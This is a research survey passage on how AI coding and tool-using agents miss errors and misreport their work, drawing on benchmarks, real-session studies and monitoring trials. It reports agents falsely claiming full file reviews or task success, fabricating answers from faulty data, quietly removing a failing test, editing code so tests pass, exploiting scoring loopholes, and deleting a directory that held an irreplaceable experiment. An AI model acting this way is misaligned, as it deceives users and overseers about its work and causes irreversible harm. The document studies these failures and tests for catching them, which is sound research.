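*FeatureArc* reports similar results, although failure was far more common there. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test. Of these stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Of the stages that ended with a failing self-test, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests. If a failing self-test counts as a rejection, these figures imply that self-tests rejected about 18% of the wrong stages and accepted about 86% of the right ones. This gives a J of 0.04, barely better than chance.

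Passing self-tests are less reliable after a failed stage, which is when they matter most. Hidden tests confirmed 71% of passing self-tests that followed a passed stage, but only 24.5% of those that followed a failed one. The agent sees the same message in both cases and nearly always misses the earlier failure, so it has no reason to trust the message less after a failed stage.

Gaps in the tests explain only part of this. In about two-thirds of the stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, and 54.9% of these stages passed the hidden tests. The pass rate was 42.1% for the stages where the checks covered only some of the criteria. Stages with complete coverage can still fail if a test calls the right function but checks for the wrong result, like the shop's test that checks for 160 euros.

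The agents usually had the information they needed. One of the researchers examined 60 stages in which the agents' self-tests covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification stated the expected result that the code failed to produce. In 12, the expected result followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the project's existing code.

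Some of these errors were plain contradictions between the specification and the code. In 228 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests could not run because the agent's code was incompatible with them. The most common reason was an interface mismatch, such as a missing function or a parameter of the wrong type. Of the missing names, 44% appeared in the current specification and 31% in an earlier one, so an agent could have found these by checking its code against a list of the names in the specifications.

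Writing the tests before any code helped in the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, but it does not stop a model from misreading the specification. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites, depending on the model. The suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, but these figures come from at most 20 projects per model. An agent that relies on such tests will often try to fix correct code.

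This gives agents a reason to distrust a failing test as well. In 321 of the 367 *FeatureArc* stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or present before that work began. Many of these dismissals may have been correct, since 45% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests. But the agent seldom had grounds for them. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, which takes one or two commands, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. In at least 43 of a sample of 300 silent misses from BOBA-Bench, the agent's own test output included a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

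Even the check on the starting code can mislead an agent, as another BOBA-Bench case shows. In the lkml project, request 2 specified a text format with no colon between a name and an opening bracket. Claude Fable 5 implemented it correctly. Two of the project's visible tests still required the colon, because the developers' updated versions were among the hidden tests. Request 4 was only for a new function that handles lists. Working on it in a new conversation, the agent saw the two old tests fail and confirmed that they had also failed before its change. It then added the colon "so all tests pass", reported that all 87 passed, and submitted. Two hidden tests from requests 2 and 3 now failed.

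The tests were outdated partly because of how the benchmark was set up, since a developer on the real project would have had the new versions. The other nine models did not change the format and passed. Fable 5 had correctly established that the failure was old, but it could not determine from this whether the test or the code was wrong. Only request 2 could have shown which was wrong, and the agent no longer had it. Three requests later, the agent's changes made both tests pass again, and every hidden test passed at the end of the chain.

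## Comparisons of agents' reports with what they did

An agent that has missed a bug can still describe its work truthfully. When Claude Fable 5 added the unwanted colon in the lkml project, it had in fact run the 87 visible tests, and they had passed. A report can also be wrong about the work itself, for example by saying the agent read a file it never opened, and anyone with the log can refute such a statement.

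Few users look at the log, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes how a developer usually hands over a task, steps away, returns to a message about edited files and passing tests, perhaps glances at the changes and moves on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that other AI systems rely on these reports too. An agent that resumes the work in a new session may build on a false report, and a model judge may give credit for success that is only claimed in the report.

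When an agent writes a false report of what it did, the evidence against the report is in its context window, unless the harness has shortened the history. Lack of knowledge may explain why an agent misses a bug, but it is a poor explanation for a false statement about which files the agent opened.

### Reviews that skip files

OverclaimBench, a benchmark by Smyth and colleagues, has five review tasks. An agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews the configuration of a company's servers (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), checks mathematical proofs (240) or plans a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519). It must write a one-page brief and state how it scoped its review. All the tools work, and each collection of files fits in the context windows of all eight commercial models tested.

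The commercial models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three tasks involving code, which Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs. One distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened, so an agent could skim or search the files and still get full credit. If any file remained unopened, a model judge classified the report by whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a full review.

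| Model | Every file opened | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
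| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

In 67.9% of all runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, its report misled the user, more often by a false claim (52.8%) than by omission (27.5%). This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the judge assessed the reports again, its verdicts mostly changed between false claim and omission, so the 80.4% total is more reliable than the split. However, the judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and repeating its assessments can't reveal a bias towards or against other Claude models.

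In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra misled by omission when it wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 stated in one of its proof reviews that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

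Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The comparison pools tasks of varying difficulty, which may explain part of the difference. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

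In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Agents that had seen all the lines needed to recognise a defect still failed to report it 17% of the time. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes corrected the faulty step while restating it, then approved the proof without mentioning the change. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. If so, a model's report that it checked every line may describe its reconstruction rather than the actual document.

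These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues report that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also report that they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Claude models at a disadvantage.

### Dividing the review among subagents

Agents may skip files because a long review is tedious to do in sequence. If so, sharing the work should help. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. The last row of the table is derived from the two rows above it.

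| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an unopened file | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made the reviews better and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was even less likely to learn about it. This may be because the main agent receives what its subagents send back but not everything they read, so it may repeat a false claim without detecting the error.

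### Whether the agent knows

An overclaim need not be deliberate. Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for what they saw, and tested neither.

Training may reward reports that look complete. If a grader doesn't check the work behind a convincing summary, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to cover everything. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have penalized models for claiming work they hadn't done, and such claims would appear only when the work became long or dull.

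OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made similar false claims because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Sometimes an agent's report leaves out a fact that the agent has clearly noticed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, shows a real session in which an agent had to convert a set of tests. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. Immediately afterwards, its report listed the tests as converted, with a tick, and did not mention the removal among the results shown. The agent must have noticed the removal, since it had just written it down, though this doesn't prove that it planned to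 deceive.

### Claims of success that the database contradicts

A false success is a claim that a task is done when the system's state shows it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how common such claims are in 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. A program had compared the final state of each run with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that announce success, such as "has been cancelled", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". He also labelled 200 of the messages by hand, and his labels matched the search results for 91.5% of them.

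In the airline and shop tasks, between 45% and 48% of failed runs ended in a false success. That is about one in ten of all runs, because most runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended with an announcement of success, 11% to 12% of these announcements were false, which is the more useful figure for a customer.

In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failed runs ended in a false success. The simulated customer could also check the state, for example whether the phone worked again, and would soon have noticed a false claim. This suggests that independent checks by the user may discourage false claims, but the 3% is 15 runs from one kind of task, so Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

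The rates also varied by model, from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, but it reasoned that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

Some false successes are honest mistakes. If an agent moves a passenger to the wrong flight and writes "your reservation has been updated", it has described its action correctly but failed the task. The phrase search can't distinguish this from a refund that the agent announced but never made, so the false success rate doesn't measure how often agents overclaim.

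Advani found an even higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents write code to operate the apps and can end a task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In failed runs where agents recorded a result, they recorded "success" 75.8% of the time. The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%).

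The AppWorld figure is weak evidence about current agents because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier. Advani also had to leave out two of the four agent designs, which always recorded "success" when they finished, and 3,120 runs that stopped without recording anything. Model judges, which a company might use to catch false claims of success, did little better than chance on either benchmark.

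### Answers built on faulty data

An agent may also give a false answer because one of its tools failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents based on 11 models responded to such obstacles by guessing results, switching to other sources or making up files. Changing the prompt helped only a little. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined which failures lead to invented answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call in each run go wrong. Some faults were obvious, such as a refusal to open a file, while others returned output that looked normal, such as a table with half its rows missing.

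Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. They fabricated an answer, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek V4, 18.7% with Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Both Llama models date from 2024. The kind of fault explained more of the variation than the choice of model, as these results for five of the nine faults suggest.

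| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | No answer, or failure admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, an agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the correct figure was 48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows. The agent added correctly, and every number it added came from a tool. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts damaged data at first contact and builds its answer on it. When a fault made a tool return partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Faults of these two types account for about half of all fabrications. Silent ingestion doesn't explain all fabrications, because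 the rest followed faults that normally produce a visible error.

The researchers tested whether the content of the tool's response mattered by keeping the fault in the same place and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain message that the data was unavailable.

Asking an agent to be honest doesn't help if it hasn't noticed the missing rows, because it isn't hiding anything. An instruction never to state a value that no tool had returned lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but for partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Written reasoning before each action did help. When the researchers removed it, fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and to 52% for partial data.

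Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second model that follows the agent's work. The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error appears in the log, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent submits, code checks whether the main values in its answer appear in any tool result, and recalculates simple sums, averages and counts. The monitor then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

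This raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code checks accounted for much of the drop in fabrication, which was 13.4% without the monitor's final check on the question. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where agents fabricated most, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted because no error message had appeared. The code checks can't help much either, since a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. To catch the error, the monitor would need the expected row count.

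### What reports from real sessions leave out

The experiments above used tasks that agents were likely to fail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich instead studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They had a model split each final report into claims, then matched the claims to the tool calls in the log. In the 5,115 sessions where they could make this match, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model given only the report scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 at reconstructing the kinds of action in the log.

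A report can omit actions without being false. A typical session had 59 actions, many of them routine steps such as opening a file, and a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so if an agent edits ten files and reports "updated all ten files", nine of the edits count as omitted. The typical report contained four claims and could therefore cover at most four of the 59 actions, or 7%, however informative it was. The figure mainly reflects how short the reports are. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

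The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the result was unreliable. A model judged whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match. One of the researchers then judged 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of them and the researcher accepted 36%, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.185). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's count, in which 35.3% of all claims lacked support. They think this figure is more likely too low than too high because the model accepted the agent's claims too readily.

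The failed check does little to undermine the figure of one in eleven, since a lenient model would match too many actions rather than too few. But it means the study measures how much reports leave out, not how often they are wrong. Some of the hand-checked claims were clear overclaims. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, the agent announced a request to merge the code that does not appear in the log.

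Yang and colleagues provide a better estimate of how often real reports are wrong. They drew 435 reports from the same collection, one per session. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found that 37.2% of reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not fully establish. A missing test alone did not count. This is a share of reports, so it can't be compared directly with the other study's 35.3% of claims. If a third of all claims lacked support and reports typically contained four claims, well over half of the reports should contain at least one unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues may have found fewer because the other study more strictly required a specific action in the log to support each claim.

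### Questions that a report cannot answer

Counting actions gives opening a file the same weight as discovering a serious risk. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study, instead measured whether a reader of the reports could answer questions about the state of the work. Agents worked on 37 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified in four stages: investigating the problem, repairing it, testing the repair and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a model wrote questions about what had happened, including failed attempts, decisions and open problems. The same model then answered the questions using different parts of the record. The table gives the scores on 4,799 questions.

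| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| A reader with the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| A reader with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A reader with the full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

The agents could therefore supply most of the missing information, but a user has to know what to ask. In one repair to Django, a framework for building websites, the agent recognised that its change could affect some of a site's users. If they changed their password and then opened the site on another device, they might get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent's reports did not convey this, so someone who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

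The gap remained across 30 tasks in which the final code passed the hidden tests and the agent had just been explicitly told to assess the remaining risks. Readers of the reports scored 57.1%, compared with 91.9% for readers of the full record.

A model wrote the questions from the full record, which favours details found only there, some of which may not matter to a user. To check this, Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether the answers to a sample of 200 questions would help someone supervising the work. On the questions that both models considered relevant, the gap was 36 points, close to the overall gap of 41 points. No human supervisor took part in this check. The 37 tasks were also not a random sample and included too few difficult ones.

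Often the report had mentioned a fact but said too little about it. Two people examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover; one attributed 55% of the gap to such cases and the other 59%. In one case, the report referred to a test with a fake database program but didn't explain that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report made no measurable difference to readers' scores, but adding the evidence behind it raised them by 19 points. Those additions drew on the correct answers, so an agent couldn't reproduce them on its own. In a fairer comparison, a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, and readers' scores rose by 8 points.

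## Records of agent runs and real sessions

An agent's report describes its work, but the log also shows what the agent did after it went wrong. Several research groups have studied logs from test tasks, developers' own projects and company use. Nobody planted the errors in these logs, so the researchers first had to find them, and each method of finding them misses some.

### After the first mistake

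Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data. The terminal and software runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. People marked the first wrong step in each run that had one. The table sorts the runs by result. Its two approximate numbers are calculated from the published totals.

| | One identifiable first mistake | No single first mistake |
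|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 808 |
| Task failed | about 779 | 588 |

The main results concern the 1,122 runs in the first column. Agents failed the task in 69.5% of them, never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, and carried on without correcting it in 72.6%, either by taking further actions or by declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature" of long tasks, but it occurred in only 13.7% of the runs.

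People marked the steps where agents made mistakes. Model judges then read the agent's reasoning after each marked step and recorded whether the agent acknowledged the mistake. An agent that changed course without saying so would probably count as not having noticed. Rahman and colleagues describe their results on noticing and recovery as directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

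Errors also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of this gap would exist even if no error caused another, because hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout. But the judges classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third. They attributed the rest to earlier mistakes.

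About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Solved runs can also include serious mistakes. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action.

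### Recovering without noticing

In the software runs, the agents' reasoning missed 76% of first mistakes, yet the agents solved 72% of the tasks. In the terminal runs, the agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When a software agent repairs the wrong function, the test that exposed the bug still fails, so the agent tries other functions until the test passes. It can reach the right repair without recognising that its first diagnosis was wrong. An agent in a terminal often has no such test, so it may realise that something is wrong but have no way to tell whether its next attempt is better.

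Agents solved tasks about as often whether or not they noticed a mistake. Software agents solved about three in four tasks either way, and terminal agents solved 18% when they noticed a mistake and 16% when they didn't. Combining the two groups would make noticing look harmful, but only because most of it happened in the terminal runs, where agents rarely succeeded.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. The terminal tasks may also have been harder, or the first mistakes made in them more serious.

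### Why one study finds 38.5% and another 94.9%

In *FeatureArc*, agents missed their earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. The study behind the 38.5% above counts different errors, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

Rahman and colleagues count a mistake as noticed if the agent acknowledges it at any later point in the run, even if an error message prompted it to. Agents noticed about 47% of first mistakes only after something had visibly failed, and about 14% when nothing was visibly broken. *FeatureArc* counts only errors that the agent's own checks had missed, so agents had already had a chance to fix many of the errors that a message could reveal.

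The unit of counting also differs. *FeatureArc* counts an error three times if an agent overlooks it for three further stages, while Rahman and colleagues count each run once.

The closest comparison to the 94.9% is therefore the roughly 86% of first mistakes that agents did not catch unprompted. The comparison is loose because in some of those runs an error message appeared before the agent had much chance to notice the mistake by itself. The *FeatureArc* figure is the better guide for errors that produce no message, like the shop's missing last day.

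### When developers object

Developers who use agents on their own projects often object when something goes wrong, which gives researchers another way to find errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for such objections. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, the collection used in the studies of real reports described earlier.

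GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine. An episode can involve several of the problems in this table.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
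| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or made a similar operational error | 2.9% |

Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of episodes. For example, an agent might say that an upload or a test had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. The study counts a false report only if a developer contradicted it, so 22.58% is not the share of reports that are false. Inaccurate reports and faulty code appeared in the same session somewhat more often than chance would predict.

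From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while the share of episodes involving inaccurate reports rose. The rise wasn't statistically significant within code-editor or terminal sessions taken separately, so it may partly reflect the growing number of terminal sessions, where 26.7% of episodes involved inaccurate reports, compared with 20.4% in editors.

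Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution. A developer who gets a working fix may move on without confirming it. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.52% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself in the remaining 2.99% (45 episodes).

Among operational errors, such as malformed commands and wrong file paths, the self-corrected share was 20.21%. The terminal or tool usually exposes these errors at once, so the higher share fits the pattern that Rahman and colleagues found. The comparison rests on few cases, because the 20.21% must be a share of visible resolutions. If it were a share of all operational errors, it would represent about 94 episodes, more than twice the number of self-corrections in the whole study.

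### Errors that nobody objected to

This study includes an episode only if a developer objects, so it omits errors that nobody notices and errors that the agent fixes before the developer can object. Tang and colleagues also note that developers may silently discard the agent's work or repair it themselves.

Suppose two agents each make 100 errors. The first fixes 80 unprompted, the developer objects to 10, and 10 go unnoticed. The second fixes 10 unprompted, the developer objects to 10, and 80 go unnoticed. Each agent contributes ten episodes, and nearly every visible correction follows an objection. The 91.49% therefore describes what happens after developers object and can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their own errors.

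Comparisons between settings have the same problem. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per developer message, and terminal sessions had 0.051. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks in the terminal and may watch less closely, so the lower rate there could mean that agents made fewer errors or that developers noticed fewer of them.

A complete transcript solves part of this problem, because it also contains corrections that no user requested. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, audited transcripts from three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, totalling more than 50 hours. One scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. For each correction, models then identified which participant introduced the error, which caught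 it and which fixed it. A person and two models from another developer checked samples of the results. The person confirmed 62% to 86% of them, and the models confirmed 79% to 94%.

The lead agent caught its own error in 16% to 29% of corrections, depending on the experiment, and the scientist caught the agents' errors in 8% to 18%. These agents caught their own errors fairly often, whereas such cases are almost absent from the study of developers' objections. However, Luthra and colleagues caution that later messages or events may have prompted an agent to reconsider. The transcripts also can't reveal errors that nobody caught, and all three experiments involved the same scientist, instrument and harness.

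One error shows why the scientist was still needed. The lead agent confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but didn't check whether the setting had any effect. The scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing, and a specialist agent then found and repaired the faulty code.

In the second experiment, 42% of corrections were specialist agents catching other participants' errors. The lead agent had a smaller context window in that session, and the harness shortened its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs, which suggests it had lost track of what they were doing.

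### Misbehaviour in company use

Having software examine a random sample of runs also avoids depending on users' objections. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did this at Meta, where thousands of developers use the company's coding assistant. Its model-based classifiers detected misbehaviour in 12,499 of about 42,800 runs from five weeks, or 29.2%. The agent did not follow instructions in 16.0% of the runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14.0%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. Some runs had more than one problem.

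The researchers required at least 80% of a classifier's alarms to be correct, so up to a fifth could be false. More importantly, the 29.2% doesn't measure how often agents failed to notice an error. An agent that repeats a failing command gets an error message each time, and may recognise the problem without finding a way around it. The classifiers also have no category for a run in which an agent follows every instruction and uses its tools properly but submits a function that returns 160 instead of 200.

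When Meta's Wink system detects misbehaviour during a run, it sends the agent a corrective instruction that the developer doesn't see. In runs with one such instruction, the agent recovered 90.9% of the time, as classified by a model. Recovery meant that the agent made progress and didn't repeat the misbehaviour over the next 15 steps. In runs with several instructions, the rate was 79.1%.

These rates have no comparison group, and some agents had already recovered by the time the message arrived. Controlled trials found smaller effects. Wink detected misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when it sent corrections and in 18.6% when it only monitored. In a separate trial, developers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session. In a sample of runs where the agent had not recovered, it had ignored the message in 37%.

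### Failures that look like normal output

If a failing system still produces reasonable-looking text, its tests may not detect the failure and its user may not notice it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents this in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which write digests of news and notes for its owner. Its software had 4,286 unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and 827 other automated checks.

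In eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated checks reported no problem. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd. Unit tests found almost none, partly because the list excludes failures that a test caught at once.

In four incidents, the system turned an error into plausible content. One began when a malformed character caused requests to a model to fail. A script then stored the error messages, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", where findings from the owner's notes should have been. The next model, which was supposed to look for connections between the findings, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The assistant sent this to its owner as a routine digest. The model's input contained evidence of a fault,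 but the model treated it as material for the analysis, which Kaynar and colleagues would call silent ingestion.

Ordinary scripts can fail this way too. In another of the four incidents, a model call failed and a script assembled a weekly review from leftover headings, then recorded that the model had succeeded. For months, 67 of the automated checks ran no code, so they always passed. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault and finding that the check meant to catch it still passed.

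Some incidents happened even though each part worked as designed. In one, the agent mistook a file for scratch space and wrote a note there that its task was complete. The software treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a code word when nothing needed attention, and it removed the code word before sending a reply. So the user got no answer to any message for 13 hours.

Wu studied only one system, and the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu and a Claude agent operated the system together and classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Failures still hidden at the end of the study are missing from the list.

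### Agents that found their operators' mistakes

Other case reports describe agents that found and reported errors. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), research agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026. Some found faults in the materials Ganesan had prepared. Two agents independently reported that a checking program crashed because it still contained unfilled placeholders. Another noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical. A fourth found that some code produced invalid numbers at one point of a known solution, and documented a repair.

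These reports show that agents can question the materials they receive and tell the operator what is wrong. They are weaker evidence that agents detect their own errors, because the mistakes were Ganesan's, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models correct other people's errors more readily than their own. Some of the faults were also easy to notice because they caused a crash or produced an invalid number. The reports don't show how often agents report the faults they encounter, since Ganesan doesn't count the ones they left unreported.

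In the same project, however, agents exploited badly designed scoring rules four times. In two of these cases, they described the loophole in their own notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading the notes and reports would have been an easy way to detect it.

Ganesan also let the system choose problems and write its own scoring rules. In one such run, the goal was a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent that wrote the scoring rule entered the range backwards:

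| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (starting solution) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (existing record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

A second agent audited the rule, read it as its author had intended, and reported a score of 0.545 for the record. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this didn't match the actual score of about 0.455, but didn't find out why. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would have ranked it below the existing record and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier task and caught it before any agent started work.

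In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their failed pilot experiments and asked it to improve their harness. The model relied too heavily on a single run and made broad changes, none of which seemed to address the fundamental problems the researchers had identified.

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a mathematical document for conversion into computer-checked proofs. The agent also reviewed its own work in simulated peer reviews, but it overlooked many errors, such as missing definitions and wrong assumptions, that a human expert later found. The agent's work also revealed that the expert who wrote a separate version by hand had confused two definitions and wrongly assumed that one property, minimality, was too trivial to state.

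## Trials of outside checks

A company that doesn't trust an agent to catch its own errors can have the work checked by another model, a trained classifier, a proof checker or a person. A useful check rejects wrong work without rejecting much correct work, and its verdict helps the agent fix the errors.

### A second model as reviewer

In BOBA-Bench's paired test, models judged finished code. Each review took place in a fresh copy of the project, where the reviewer could run the code and write its own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool time. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong. Cuadron and Gupta report that the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The table shows seven of the ten models.

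| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

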